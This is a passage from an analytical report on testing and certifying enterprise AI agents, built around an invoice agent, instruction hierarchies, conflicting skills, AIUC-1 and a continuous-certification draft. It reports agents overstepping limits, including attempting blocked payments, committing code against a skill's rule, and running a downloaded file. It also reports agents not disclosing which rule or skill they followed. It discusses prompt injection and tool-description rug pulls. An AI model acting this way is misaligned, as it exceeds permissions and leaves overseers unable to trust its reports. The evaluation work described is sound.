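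Seven models attempted each task once, for 840 runs. The outcome was right in 582 runs, but 466 of those (80.1%) failed the process check. The remaining 116 runs, or 13.8% of all 840, passed both checks.

The gap was widest in banking, where 94.3% of runs reached the right outcome but only 5.7% passed both checks. GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash tied on outcomes at 77.5%, but GLM-5.1 passed both checks in 21.7% of runs and DeepSeek in 13.3%. Most differences between models are too small to support a ranking, as only six of the 21 comparisons were statistically significant. The seven models tested don't include the strongest models of October 2026. GPT-6 Astra appears only as an alternative judge, and using it raised the share passing both checks by less than one percentage point on the 720 runs it scored.

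The headline figure depends heavily on the language model judge, which alone identified 329 of the 466 failures. An expert reviewed 120 of the runs. The reported accuracy rates imply that the judge marked 87 of these as failures and the expert marked 93, so the judge was, if anything, slightly lenient. However, Yu and colleagues had used the same runs to refine the judge, which probably makes the judge's agreement with the expert look stronger than it would on new runs.

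The checklist may not accurately represent the law. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the regulations were turned into test rules, and some rules come from an institution's own workflow. For example, the insurance tasks require the agent to read a policy summary before checking who may make a report, but none of the cited regulations requires that order. Yu and colleagues therefore present a failure as a breach of the benchmark's rules, not as proof of illegality. Genesys, which sells customer-service software, co-funded the work and employs one of its authors.

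### Attempts that the software blocks

The Enterprise Autonomy Benchmark (version 1.2, November 2026) tests the point at which an agent needs approval. It runs three cases, three times each. Any attempt to submit before approval counts as a failure, even if the software blocks it.

Such a strict rule makes sense because only the block prevented the attempted action, and a change of permissions can remove the block. If the invoice agent often tries to release payments and the payment system refuses, change 5 will turn those attempts into payments. But a certificate for a complete configuration covers the block too, and in that configuration the agent did no harm. A certifier could report attempts and completed actions separately. Readers could then see from the number of attempts how much the certificate depends on that one permission.

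Nine runs are very few, though. An agent that tries to submit early in one run out of ten would pass all nine 39% of the time. Nine clean runs only show that the failure rate is probably below 28%, by the calculation used for attack tests.

CXBench also counts blocked attempts. Normally its runtime submits the draft after the customer confirms it, and the agent has no permission to submit. When Yu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 that permission, the share of runs passing both checks fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. But the scoring rules still prohibited the agent from submitting anything itself. Without the checks specific to direct submission, the share was 18.3%, and chance could explain the remaining difference from 20.8%. Most of the drop came from a conflict between the new permission and a scoring rule, which a tester could have found by reading both.

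### Contradictory instructions

When a request contradicts a policy, operators usually expect the agent to follow the policy. Model developers train for this with an instruction hierarchy, in which the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks tool output. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 14 open-weight models on 1,080 scenarios in which no reply could satisfy all the instructions. In one, the operator's policy specifies one capitalization style for field names, while the repository's settings, the user, a tool's reply and a saved note each specify another.

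A system prompt normally differs from other instructions in its position, the role under which the software sends it, and its label. Laddha and colleagues kept the wording fixed and varied each of these separately. Position had a large effect. Depending on the model, the first of two conflicting instructions prevailed 72% to 95% of the time when they shared a message, and 23% to 63% of the time when they came in separate messages.

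The system role protected the operator's instruction less than expected. When an operator's instruction at the start conflicted with later instructions, the Qwen models followed the later ones in most cases. OpenAI's gpt-oss models mostly followed the operator's instruction when they acted on either. In tasks that involved calling tools or writing files, every model followed a policy less often when it came first in the real system message than when the same text came first as a labelled message from the user.

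The replies also rarely mentioned the conflict. A keyword search found that at most 2.9% of those that followed one of two conflicting instructions noted it or hedged. A clerk reading the invoice agent's drafts might therefore never learn that the agent had chosen between two rules.

These were open-weight models with up to 122 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to the invoice agent's commercial model. But the experiment identifies a risk in change 2 that is unrelated to network access. A runtime update can rearrange the messages the model receives, which may change which rule the model follows even if the policy's wording stays the same.

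### Two skills for the same job

Skills conflict most obviously when they do the same job. Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad (2026), in *One Skill Takes Over*, wrote 16 pairs of such skills, including two for writing the notes that accompany code changes. Each skill has six rules and a worked example. One rule in each skill contradicts a rule in the other, but three rules in each are unrelated to the other skill, so a good output could follow those three rules from both skills.

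Seven models followed 93% to 99% of a skill's rules when they had that skill alone, and 61% to 62% when they also had a rival skill. Adding an unrelated skill made no difference. In 45% to 78% of outputs, the model followed all three of one skill's independent rules and none of the other's. The worked examples caused most of this, because each showed an output that followed only one skill and the models copied its format.

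Telling the model which skill had priority did not get it to follow the lost rules. When Claude Opus 5.5 merged each pair into one file with one example, all seven models followed 96% to 99% of the rules that could be followed together. The skills were artificial, and the strongest models tested, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B, are no longer new, but the loss was about the same for a model with 4 billion parameters as for these two.

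In *One Skill Too Many*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined 20,947 public code repositories and estimated that nearly one in four installed skills is installed alongside another that does the same job. They then tested 312 pairs of skills with three models in Claude Code, where the model sees only each skill's name and short description until it opens the skill. Adding a similar skill reduced use of the original by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for an unrelated skill. The agents still completed as many tasks as before.

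The average harm was modest. Yan and colleagues looked at requirements that only the original skill contained and that a competent model would not meet without it. Agents met these requirements 5.6 percentage points less often after a similar skill was added. One case was more serious. A project's skill for saving progress prohibited any change to the code's version history, but with a similar skill installed, the agent committed the work anyway, completed the task and did not mention which skill it had used. When a similar skill replaced the original, only 0.9% of final replies named the skill the agent had used.

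When two skills conflict, their locations can determine which one an agent uses. If a personal skill and a project skill share a name, Claude Code uses the personal one, Gemini CLI and Copilot CLI use the project one, and Codex lists both. A manifest should therefore record each skill's location, and a certifier should not assume that the same set of skills will behave the same way in another harness.

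Yan and colleagues also found a way to intervene. The agent almost always chose its skill before changing any file, and when they blocked its first attempt to read the similar skill, it switched to the original in 96% of cases. This works if the operator knows which skill should take precedence. For a £200 overcharge, the company would have to decide that.

### Components approved one at a time

Components can also cause harm in combination even when they don't contradict each other. Suppose the finance team approves a skill that reads the ledger, and the purchasing team approves one that emails suppliers about disputes. An agent with both skills can send one supplier's prices to another, which neither team approved. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) points out that companies' access management systems were not designed to evaluate such combinations.

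*Runaway Reaction* (2026) formalizes the problem by representing a skill as the set of action sequences its capabilities allow. A skill that can only read allows one sequence, and so does a skill that can only send. Together they allow four: read, send, read then send, and send then read. If the combination is safe, both skills are safe, because it includes everything each could do alone. But two safe skills can form an unsafe combination. Only "read then send" can leak a file, and an examiner who checks each skill separately never considers that sequence.

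Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, checked 1,520 skills from ClawHub, a public registry, for ten forbidden combinations of capabilities, such as reading files and sending data over the network. Individually, 651 of the skills contained none of the ten. Their scanner flagged 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of these skills for containing at least one forbidden combination.

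Most of those flags were false alarms. The scanner searches text and code for telltale patterns. A person reviewed 200 flagged matches and upheld about 18% of them, weighted by how common each combination was. Since one pair can match several combinations, Wang and colleagues estimate that at most 6.8% of the pairs are risky. That upper bound is about 14,000 pairs in one registry, and checking each skill individually would have missed all of them.

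An agent with a risky pair of skills won't necessarily do harm. Wang and colleagues also installed selected pairs of skills and directly asked models to download and run a file. Claude Haiku 4.5 downloaded the file in all 39 trials and ran it in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a control, models complied most often with no skills installed, so the request and the model mattered more in this test than the combination of skills.

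*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) found a much stronger effect from combining skills. In its tests, one skill identifies a target and another can act on it. The harmful action almost never occurred with either skill alone (0% and 1.4%), but occurred in about a third of runs with both. That rate exceeded 90% for DeepSeek V4 and was much lower for several other models. The two results are compatible because a combination matters most when one component supplies something that the other lacks, such as the account number to pay.

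### How many combinations there are

Twenty skills form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. Since each skill can be present or absent, they also form 2^20 = 1,048,576 subsets. Testing each subset for one minute would take about two years. A 21st skill adds 20 pairs and doubles the number of subsets.

Combinatorial testing avoids most of this work by covering every small group of components rather than every subset. One run with ten skills tests 45 pairs at once, so eight well-chosen runs can cover all 190. The tester leaves every skill out of the first run, then installs each skill in four of the other seven, never using the same four for two skills. There are 35 ways to choose four runs out of seven, which is enough for 20 skills. Any two choices share at least one run, because 4 + 4 is more than 7, so every pair of skills is tested together. No two choices are identical, so each skill in a pair is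 also tested without the other.

A 21st skill takes one of the unused choices. The tester repeats four runs with the new skill added, and the total stays at eight.

However, this counts only which skills are installed. If an agent has both skills in a pair but receives a task for neither, the tester learns nothing about the pair, so the tester still needs tasks that could trigger each pair. The runs other than the first also contain more than 11 skills on average. When a run fails, the tester has to find out which skills caused the failure, and a skill that takes over can hide a conflict between two others.

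### Whether the evidence from ordinary software carries over

Studies of software failures support testing factors in small groups. The US standards institute, NIST, reports that one or two factors caused most failures and three or more caused progressively fewer, a pattern it calls the interaction rule. NIST has seen no failure that involved more than six factors, and it describes testing every group of four to six as "effectively exhaustive", within reason.

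In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo apply that conclusion only where behaviour doesn't depend on complex sequences of events and variables have a small set of discrete values. Agents often violate both conditions. They work over many steps, and Razmara and colleagues could often change which of two conflicting skills an agent followed by changing the order in which they loaded them. Whether a skill is installed is a discrete variable, but the wording of a skill or an email is not.

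The explanation for the rule doesn't fully apply to agents either. Kacker and Kuhn, in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, reproduce the pattern with a model based partly on how branch conditions are distributed in code. The harness, the payment system and the rule that sends large invoices to a manager all have such conditions. But a language model's choice between two skills doesn't come from branches that a programmer wrote, so there is less reason to expect the same pattern in those choices.

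Experience with combinatorial testing of other neural networks also suggests caution. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that these tests have aimed at diverse inputs and coverage, not at predicting how interactions affect behaviour. *M$^3$-Test* (2026), on models that answer questions about images, cites evidence that tests can activate more of a network without finding more defects. It also stresses that what a test guarantees depends on what the tester treats as a factor. For example, a design that varies only which skills are present guarantees nothing about their order or location.

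The experiments on agents can't settle this question, because most tested only pairs of components and so could not find failures that need three. Willison's combination of private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out is a well-known example. If a different skill supplies each of these, no pair of skills is enough to cause the failure. Twenty skills form 1,140 groups of three. Combinatorial testing is still a sensible way to choose runs for an agent, but certifiers should not repeat the claim that it is "effectively exhaustive".

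### What a comparison of documents can find

A tester can find some conflicts before the agent runs by comparing the policy with each skill, the skills with each other, and the permissions with the policy and the skills.

| Conflict | Visible in documents and permissions | Visible only in a run |
|---|---|---|
| Request against policy | Requests for which the policy has no clear answer | Whether the agent follows the request or the policy |
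| Skill against policy | Rules that contradict each other | Whether the agent loads the skill, and which rule it follows |
| Skill against skill | Skills that do the same job, and their contradictory rules | Which skill the agent opens, and which rules it drops |
| Permission wider than policy | The extra permission | Whether the agent uses it |
| Components that are harmful together | The actions that the combination makes possible | Whether the agent takes them |

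Software can do some of the reading needed to find conflicts. *SkillFusion* (2026) uses a language model to compare pairs of rules from different skills and label each pair as contradictory, competing, redundant or compatible. When the model's reported confidence is low, the software repeats the comparison with a more adversarial prompt.

Reading the rules works best for finding plain contradictions. A person who had not seen Razmara and colleagues' labels found all 16 contradictory pairs of rules, but correctly labelled only half of the 16 pairs that could both be followed with careful arrangement, such as two rules that each require a line to come last. These pairs were also the hardest for the models to follow. Reading can also miss conflicts between skills because, as Yan and colleagues note, whether two skills conflict may depend on a request made after they are installed.

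Permissions are easier to compare than text if the tester looks in the right place, which for change 5 is the payment system. The tester can find the wider permission there without running the agent. A run might miss it, because an agent that never tries to release a payment behaves exactly as it did before.

For a new skill, the tester can read the documents first, then use runs where they leave doubt. If the agent already has 20 skills, the tester compares the new one with the policy, the permissions and each of those 20. If three pairs share a job or create a way for data to leave, each of them needs its own tasks, repeated several times and in both loading orders. The four repeated runs in the eight-run design then give the tester some chance of catching a conflict that the reading missed.

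## AIUC-1: a commercial certificate for individual agents

A company that runs all these tests on its own agent still has to convince customers that it ran them properly. AIUC-1 is a commercial standard under which outsiders test and audit an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, launched it in 2025. AIUC also sells insurance for agents, and "underwriting" means deciding which risks to insure and at what price. Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* reports that AIUC raised $15 million at its launch and that its founders came from Anthropic, the consultancy McKinsey and two AI-safety organisations, the Center for AI Safety and METR.

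AIUC had help writing the standard. In February 2026 the auditing firm Schellman (2026) named as partners the law firm Orrick, the research organisation MITRE and the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, along with a consortium of more than 60 security chiefs. Sensiba, an accounting firm that also audits agents, later put the consortium at more than 250. Some contributors sell products that AIUC certifies. UiPath, which makes software for automating office work, holds a certificate and calls itself a "Founding Technical Contributor" to the standard. Companies that build agents can help because they know a lot about how agents fail, but they also have a reason to prefer requirements they already meet.

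### What the standard contains

An annex to AIUC's *Response to Consultation* gives the requirements in full, as of the 15 July 2026 release. AIUC sent the response that month to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. The annex lists 53 numbered requirements under six headings: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. AIUC has merged two of them into others, which leaves 51 in force.

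Counts on other pages differ because the standard keeps changing. The vendor Aguardic counts 49 requirements after the same two mergers. It lists seven on data and privacy, whereas AIUC now lists eight, so at least one was added after Aguardic's count. According to Sensiba, AIUC updates the standard every quarter, so two companies with AIUC-1 certificates may have met different requirements. A buyer needs to know which release the auditor used. AIUC advises banks to record the version of the criteria used in any assessment.

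AIUC lists controls under each requirement and divides them into "shoulds" and supplemental "mays". A consultancy counted 65 mandatory and 65 optional controls for a listing on Amazon's AWS cloud marketplace, probably using an earlier release of AIUC-1.

Requirement D003, which covers unsafe tool calls, has "should" controls for restricting the agent to approved functions and tool servers, checking the details of each call, capping the rate and value of transactions, and logging every call. Human approval for sensitive actions is a "may" control. AIUC also makes two requirements on human oversight optional, one on flagging risky outputs for human review and one on letting users stop the agent. The invoice agent could therefore meet the mandatory controls without involving the clerk, who is its best protection against a forged invoice.

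### From scope to renewal

Sensiba starts by defining the product or agent to be certified, identifying the people involved and reviewing the architecture. At this stage, the company decides whether the certificate will cover the invoice agent's permissions in the payment system. If the company leaves them out, the certificate will not cover change 5, the wider credential.

According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC then works with the company to close any gaps in its policies, working practices and software. After that, AIUC runs adversarial simulations to check for invented facts, prompt injection, leaked data, unsafe tool calls and harmful output. Schellman says the simulations cover thousands of scenarios based on real incidents.

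AIUC gave the Financial Stability Board an example close to the invoice agent, in which an agent might issue an unauthorised refund or call the wrong payment tool. The tester tries to make the agent take unauthorised actions, read restricted data and make decisions outside its remit. Separately, the company shows how it has configured the tools, what transaction limits it has set and what the log of tool calls contains. The final report records the pass mark, the findings, any repairs and retests, and the remaining risk.

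UiPath announced that evaluators had tested its products in more than 2,000 scenarios, but did not say how many attacks succeeded. Even if none did, the 3/*n* bound would be 0.15% for the whole suite. The suite includes at least three products, and a product that received a third of the tests would have a bound of about 0.45%. The bound for one type of attack on one product would be higher still.

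An accredited auditor makes the last check before AIUC's decision. Sensiba (2026) describes this as a review of production code, configuration and logs, not just policies. It could show, for example, whether the invoice agent can release payments. AIUC then reviews the auditor's material and its own test results, and issues the certificate.

AIUC then repeats the technical tests at least every three months, and the company goes through a full reassessment every year. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser points out that the certificate reflects only the annual audit. He advises buyers to also ask for the latest quarterly test results.

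### Which of the seven components it covers

Under six of the 51 requirements, a third party must test the agent at least every three months. The tests cover resistance to attack, harmful output, output outside the agent's remit, customer-defined risks, tool calls and invented facts. They run on the assembled agent, so they exercise all seven components to some extent. Most of the other requirements oblige the company to have a safeguard, document or procedure, which the auditor checks.

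| Component | Third-party tests aimed at it | Main controls that the company must show | Optional or absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | None apart from the agent | Approval of the choice of model; checks on its provider | Checks that nobody has tampered with the model |
| Runtime | None apart from the agent | Encryption, authentication, limits on the services the agent can reach, logs | Sandbox; nothing specific on the harness |
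| Policy | Whether the agent stays within its remit | Risk categories; approval of material changes to the prompt; transaction caps | Human approval of sensitive actions |
| Skills | None | Nothing specific | Scans of skills for injected instructions |
| Tools | Unauthorised or out-of-scope calls | List of approved tools; checks on each call; logs | Monitoring of tool definitions for changes |
| Credentials | None by name | Secure storage; authentication of connections | A separate identity for each agent |
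| Permissions | Attempts at unauthorised actions | Limits on data and services; quarterly reviews of staff access | Permissions limited to a single subtask |

Many of the specific measures in AIUC-1 are only examples. To keep an agent within its authority, a company can restrict it to approved services, divide up the network or use another technical limit. This lets one standard fit very different agents, but two certified agents may have quite different protection as a result.

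Skills are the clearest omission. AIUC mentions them once, in an optional control on scanning an agent's settings for malicious text. Such a scan would not detect two legitimate skills that contradict each other. AIUC does not specifically require the company to compare its skills with one another or with its policy, although the tests might reveal a conflict.

The two requirements under "society", on cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction, rely mainly on the model developer's own test results. Zeltser warns buyers that a company can meet some requirements in the society and safety groups with documents alone, and suggests asking what testing was done. The warning applies more to the society group, because the safety group includes three of the six third-party tests.

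### Changes between tests

Under requirement E004, the company must decide which changes to its agent need formal approval and name a person to approve each kind. AIUC requires the list to include the choice of model, material changes to the system prompt, new or removed guardrails, changes to the users' workflow, and other changes with a material effect, such as a 10% rise or fall in performance on the company's evaluations. Under requirement C002, the company must also run its own tests before it puts such a change into service.

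The company handles all of this internally, and neither requirement obliges it to tell AIUC or its customers about a change. The July text does not state whether the certificate remains valid in the meantime. The 10% example also misses some dangerous changes, such as change 5, which would not affect a score for matching invoices to orders.

AIUC's advice to the Financial Stability Board is much stricter than its standard. It recommends that banks reassess an agent after any material change, which it defines as one that could alter the risk, weaken a control or undermine an earlier assessment. Its examples include changes to model versions, tools, external communications, credentials, permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds. After a change, the bank should work out which risks, controls and tests are affected. It can limit the reassessment to those if it can show that the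 rest of the system is unaffected. If the change takes the agent outside the limits the bank approved, the bank should reconsider whether to use it at all.

These are the results for the six changes to the invoice agent:

| Change | Company's own approval under E004 | What else in AIUC-1 might catch it | Trigger in AIUC's advice to banks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. New model version | Probably, as a choice of model | Next quarterly tests | Model version |
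| 2. Open network access | Only if the old limit counts as a guardrail | Limits on the services the agent can reach | External communications |
| 3. Dispute skill | Probably, as a change to the workflow | Optional scan of skills | None by name; "intended use" is closest |
| 4. Rewritten tool description | Unlikely, since an outside firm makes the change | Optional monitoring of tool definitions | Tools |
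| 5. Permission to release payments | Not by name | Quarterly tests of tool calls; access reviews | Permissions; transaction authority |
| 6. Higher approval limit | Probably, as a change to a guardrail or the workflow | Transaction caps, if the limit counts as one | Approval thresholds |

Under the advice to banks, changes 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6 match named triggers, and change 3 would probably qualify too. AIUC-1 clearly covers far fewer. The difference may be partly deliberate, because a bank that deploys an agent knows its own permissions and thresholds, whereas a vendor with many customers may not know theirs. But AIUC-1 also applies to companies that run their own agents, and the invoice company could comply fully with E004 without treating change 5 as a change to its AI system.

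Change 4 could be a rug pull like those in *MCPSecBench*. AIUC has an optional control for this, which is to monitor tool definitions for unauthorised changes after approval. Without that control, the server stays on the approved list and the agent reads the new description immediately.

The quarterly tests have a fair chance of catching change 5, because a tester looking for unauthorised actions would try to get a payment released. The attempt will reveal the change only if the tester uses the live credential. If the company supplies a test copy of the payment system in which the agent's account still has its old permissions, the attempt will fail and the company will pass. The tester also has to know that releasing payments is forbidden, which is another reason to write that rule into the policy.

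Even a good test may come long after a change to the agent's configuration. If the administrator widens the credential the day after a test, the next test could be three months away. At 100 invoices per working day, the agent would process more than 6,000 in that time.

### Auditors, certified companies and institutional backing

AIUC itself accredits the auditors. Schellman became the first in February 2026. Its announcement also mentions that it was the first body that ANAB, an American accreditation organisation, accredited for ISO/IEC 42001. That accreditation covers audits of management systems, not AIUC-1, though a reader of the announcement could easily think it covers both.

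Sensiba has described how it became an auditor. It received provisional accreditation in the summer of 2026, then audited Cresta, which sells an AI platform for customer service, while AIUC observed (a "witness audit"). It announced full accreditation on 4 November. Watching an auditor work is a better check than reading its application, but AIUC also wrote the standard and needs auditors to sell more certificates.

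Larger institutions have begun to work with AIUC. In October 2026 the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a partnership with the company. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the two call their offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents. It combines AIUC-1 with SOC 2, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The AICPA governs SOC 2, a widely used report on a service company's general controls. The British Standards Institution also offers the AIUC-1 certificate (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*).

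The AICPA's involvement could make AIUC-1 much more common, since many companies already buy SOC 2 reports from accountants. If the AICPA took over supervising auditors, that would also answer some of the criticism, but there is no sign of that so far. Sensiba's announcement, about two weeks after the partnership, mentions the AICPA but still names AIUC as the accrediting body.

The voice-software company ElevenLabs got the first certificate, according to Aguardic. Fieldguide (2026), which sells software to auditors, announced its own in May. BlackLine, whose software handles companies' financial operations, is the certified company closest to the invoice example. It claims to be the first certified "agentic financial operations platform" (Bramwell, 2026). UiPath and Fieldguide also claim to be the first in their categories, which suggests that the market is still small.

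These announcements mostly concern platforms and groups of products, although Sensiba describes AIUC-1 as a way to evaluate "individual agents and agent systems". If the invoice agent were a vendor's certified product, the company that bought it would still choose the £10,000 limit, issue the credential and connect the outside tool server. AIUC itself advises banks that a provider's certificate doesn't show that a particular use is properly configured and controlled. A document dividing security duties between vendor and customer would help, but AIUC-1 makes it optional.

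### Who chooses and who pays

Zeltser's first criticism is that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor decides what counts as an agent and which one to certify. The vendor also chooses which tools, data flows and operating setting to include. AIUC has since proposed definitions of "AI agent" and "agentic system" for the Financial Stability Board's glossary, and the second covers prompts, tools, identities, permissions and human oversight. But the July requirements still contain no definition. A vendor can therefore certify its safest agent and advertise the certificate alongside all its agents. Zeltser advises buyers to check which agent, tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered. If the report refers only to "the agent", it probably doesn't cover what the buyer will use.

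The vendor also chooses its auditor. Auditing firms compete for repeat business, and Zeltser recalls that promises of "fast and easy" reports have threatened the credibility of SOC 2. An AIUC-1 auditor has the same reason to be lenient with a client. AIUC's tests provide a partial check, because an auditor cannot make a vulnerable agent pass them.

Zeltser considers AIUC's combination of roles the most serious problem. AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser reports Zack Korman's argument that there is a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser compares the arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them and the ratings became inflated.

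AIUC also helps companies close the gaps in their controls before it tests them, which adds to this conflict because it may end up judging its own advice. Schellman says its own findings are objective because it acts only as an assessor, never as a consultant, and by that reasoning AIUC's findings are less objective.

AIUC acknowledges its commercial interest in outside assurance. It also warns that relying on a few assurance providers or testing methods can produce "correlated false confidence". For example, if AIUC's scenarios all miss an attack, every certified agent may be vulnerable to it.

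### Insurance as an incentive for honest certification

AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict. If AIUC certifies and insures a dangerous agent, AIUC bears the losses. Credit-rating agencies had no comparable stake in the securities they rated. An insurer also learns about failures when customers file claims, and it can use that information to write better tests.

How well this works depends on how much of the loss AIUC bears. The insurance is optional, according to SafeBase (2026), which sells software for security reviews. If a certified company doesn't buy it, AIUC earns the fee and pays nothing when the agent fails.

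AIUC probably also passes most of the risk to other insurers, unless it has raised far more money since its launch. SafeBase reports cover of up to $50 million, more than three times what AIUC raised at launch, so a single large claim could exhaust that money. If so, the other insurers have a strong interest in strict tests, but AIUC runs the tests.

These two points affect whether AIUC has a financial reason to refuse to certify a doubtful agent. Let *F* be the income it gives up by refusing, *D* the covered losses expected from the agent, *s* the chance that the agent's owner buys the insurance, and *r* the share of each loss that AIUC pays itself. Leaving premiums aside, refusing saves AIUC more than it gives up only if *s* × *r* × *D* is greater than *F*.

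In an invented example, *F* is $50,000 and *D* is $1 million. If every certified company buys the insurance and AIUC pays all losses itself, it can expect to lose 20 times what it earns, so it should refuse to certify the agent. If one company in four buys the insurance and AIUC pays a tenth of each loss, the expected cost falls to $25,000 and certifying the agent is profitable.

Premiums weaken the incentive further. An insurer that knows an agent is risky can charge more, lower the limit or decline to insure it. AIUC could respond to a poor test result in the same way and still issue a certificate that looks the same as any other.

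Some harm never leads to an insurance claim. If the invoice agent leaks one supplier's prices to another, the first supplier may never find out. The insurance gives AIUC little reason to look for such failures, even though SafeBase lists data leakage among the covered risks.

AIUC's reply is therefore strongest for agents that it insures for large sums while bearing most of the potential loss itself. A buyer can ask the vendor whether it has the insurance, what the limit and exclusions are, and which insurer would pay. If AIUC has certified an agent but declined to insure it on normal terms, the buyer has reason to ask why.

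## The Cloud Security Alliance's draft scheme for continuous certification

Under AIUC-1, a change to an agent may go unnoticed for up to three months between tests. To close this gap, the Cloud Security Alliance, the industry association that helped write AIUC-1, proposed in a draft white paper of March 2026 that operators of certified agents keep supplying data on how the agents behave in service. An agent's entry in a public registry would change if its behaviour got worse.

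### A proposal, not a working scheme

The Alliance has not adopted the draft, as far as its public pages show in November 2026. For its existing assurance programme, STAR for AI, the Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* lists two levels. Neither is specific to agents or involves continuous certification. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) describes the same two levels as the path to certification.

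For agents, the Alliance has instead turned to AIUC-1. In June the Cloud Security Alliance (2026) announced that organisations in its registry can add the AIUC-1 mark to their entries if they hold an AIUC-1 certificate. Customers can therefore already learn something about a provider's agents from the registry, but the evidence comes from AIUC-1's periodic tests and audits rather than continuous monitoring. Because the mark appears on the provider's entry, customers still have to ask which of the provider's agents AIUC certified.

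The Cloud Security Alliance has announced pilot audits for a separate project, the Catastrophic Risk Annex, but no pilots of the draft's agent tiers. The annex extends the Alliance's list of AI controls, and the Alliance designed it for trials on the most advanced models. THE Journal's *Cloud Security Alliance Expands Agentic AI Governance Work* (2026) reports that the Alliance launched the annex in April and acquired two specifications for agents at the same time.

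The Cloud Security Alliance may still be working on continuous certification. It describes Valid-AI-ted, its AI-driven audit software, as a tool for "continuous evaluation of agent behavior and risk posture", among other uses. Its non-profit arm, the CSAI Foundation, lists an observatory for agent behaviour and failures among its programmes. But companies can't yet apply for continuous certification, and the rules below may change before they can.

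### The existing levels and the proposed tiers

Both existing levels of STAR for AI use the AI Controls Matrix, which Bregkou describes as 247 control objectives in 18 areas. At Level 1, a provider fills in a questionnaire on how its service implements the controls and publishes the answers in the registry. No outside auditor checks the answers, although the provider can have Valid-AI-ted validate the questionnaire for an extra badge. Level 2 requires an independent assessment, which can build on an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate for information security, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for AI management, or a SOC 2 report. The Cloud Security Alliance announced in November 2025 that Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to reach Level 2.

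One control in the matrix calls for a "service Bill of Materials", a list of a service's parts that resembles a manifest. Bregkou counts it among seven AI-specific controls missing from AIUC-1's release for the second quarter of 2026. Another 97 controls have no counterpart in AIUC-1 because AIUC deliberately leaves subjects such as physical security and staffing to other standards. A provider with both Level 2 and the AIUC-1 mark has therefore had an outsider examine its general security as well as its agent.

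Neither would alert a customer when an administrator gives the invoice agent permission to release payments (change 5). The company's answers about how it manages access would still be true after the change.

The draft has three tiers for agents: self-assessment, third-party audit and continuous certification. The first two follow the pattern of the existing levels, but the audit would examine how the agent behaves when it runs. The third adds telemetry, data that a running system automatically sends to whoever monitors it.

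### The audit of runtime behaviour

The auditor would use documents, scenario tests and logs. For the invoice agent, the documents would include the policy and the list of permissions. In a scenario test, the auditor might send the agent a forged invoice and see what it drafts. The logs would cover at least 90 days of operation, where such logs exist.

The logs record the agent's real work, so they provide evidence that the scenario tests can't. At 100 invoices per working day, 90 days of logs cover about 6,400 invoices. If an auditor could check all of them and found no wrong payment drafts, the 3/*n* rule would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.05% on the rate of wrong drafts.

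That bound applies to the usual mix of invoices, which includes few attacks. If one invoice in 1,000 contains hidden instructions, the logs include about six attacks. If all six fail, the auditor can conclude only that the success rate of attacks is probably below 39%. The auditor therefore needs scenario tests to learn how the agent responds to an attack, while the logs are better evidence of how it handles ordinary invoices.

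The logs may also cover an earlier configuration of the agent. If the provider replaced the model on day 60, only the last 30 days of logs show how the current model behaves. An auditor should match each part of the log to the manifest in force at the time and count only the evidence that still applies.

The words "where they exist" make it possible to audit a new agent, which has no history. This is reasonable, since customers may want a certificate before they let an agent handle their money. But the certificate would then rest on documents and scenario tests alone, and the registry entry should show that so customers can distinguish a new agent from one with three months of clean records.

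### How telemetry would change a registry entry

Continuous certification starts with a baseline, a record of the agent's normal behaviour. For the invoice agent, this could include how many invoices it rejects, how often it calls each tool and how many drafts the clerk corrects. Alert thresholds set how far each measure may move from the baseline. If a measure crosses its threshold, the registry can show the agent as "under review". If the operator doesn't fix the problem within 30 to 90 days, the agent loses its continuous status.

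The public warning is the most useful part of this design. A customer with an ordinary certificate to rely on may not hear about a problem until the certifier withdraws the certificate, and by then the problem may be months old. An "under review" entry would let the customer ask what happened or stop accepting the agent's work during the review.

However, the status does not stop the agent. Over 30 to 90 days, the invoice agent would process about 2,100 to 6,400 more invoices unless the company switched it off. Singh's live monitor could revoke the agent's permission to operate, so its success doesn't show how much harm changing a registry entry would prevent. That depends on how many customers check the registry and what they do when they see the warning.

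A public warning also gives operators a reason to prefer loose thresholds. Suppose a company monitors 20 measures on 250 working days a year, and each measure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm on a normal day. That makes about five false alarms a year, each of which could show customers a healthy agent marked "under review". Looser thresholds would reduce false alarms but also hide more real problems. A certifier should therefore set or approve the thresholds and publish them, so that customers can tell how much has to go wrong before the entry changes.

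### Which changes need a new audit

Under the draft's change rule, an operator must give notice of a documented update within 30 days. The operator needs a new audit if the update changes the agent's identity model, tool permissions, memory architecture or orchestration role. The identity model is how the agent proves who it is and on whose behalf it acts. The memory architecture determines what the agent keeps between sessions and where. The orchestration role is the agent's place among other agents, such as whether it assigns tasks to them or receives tasks from them.

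Applied to the invoice agent, the rule gives these results:

| Change | Likely result under the draft | What could alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. New model version | Notice | None of the four triggers mentions the language model |
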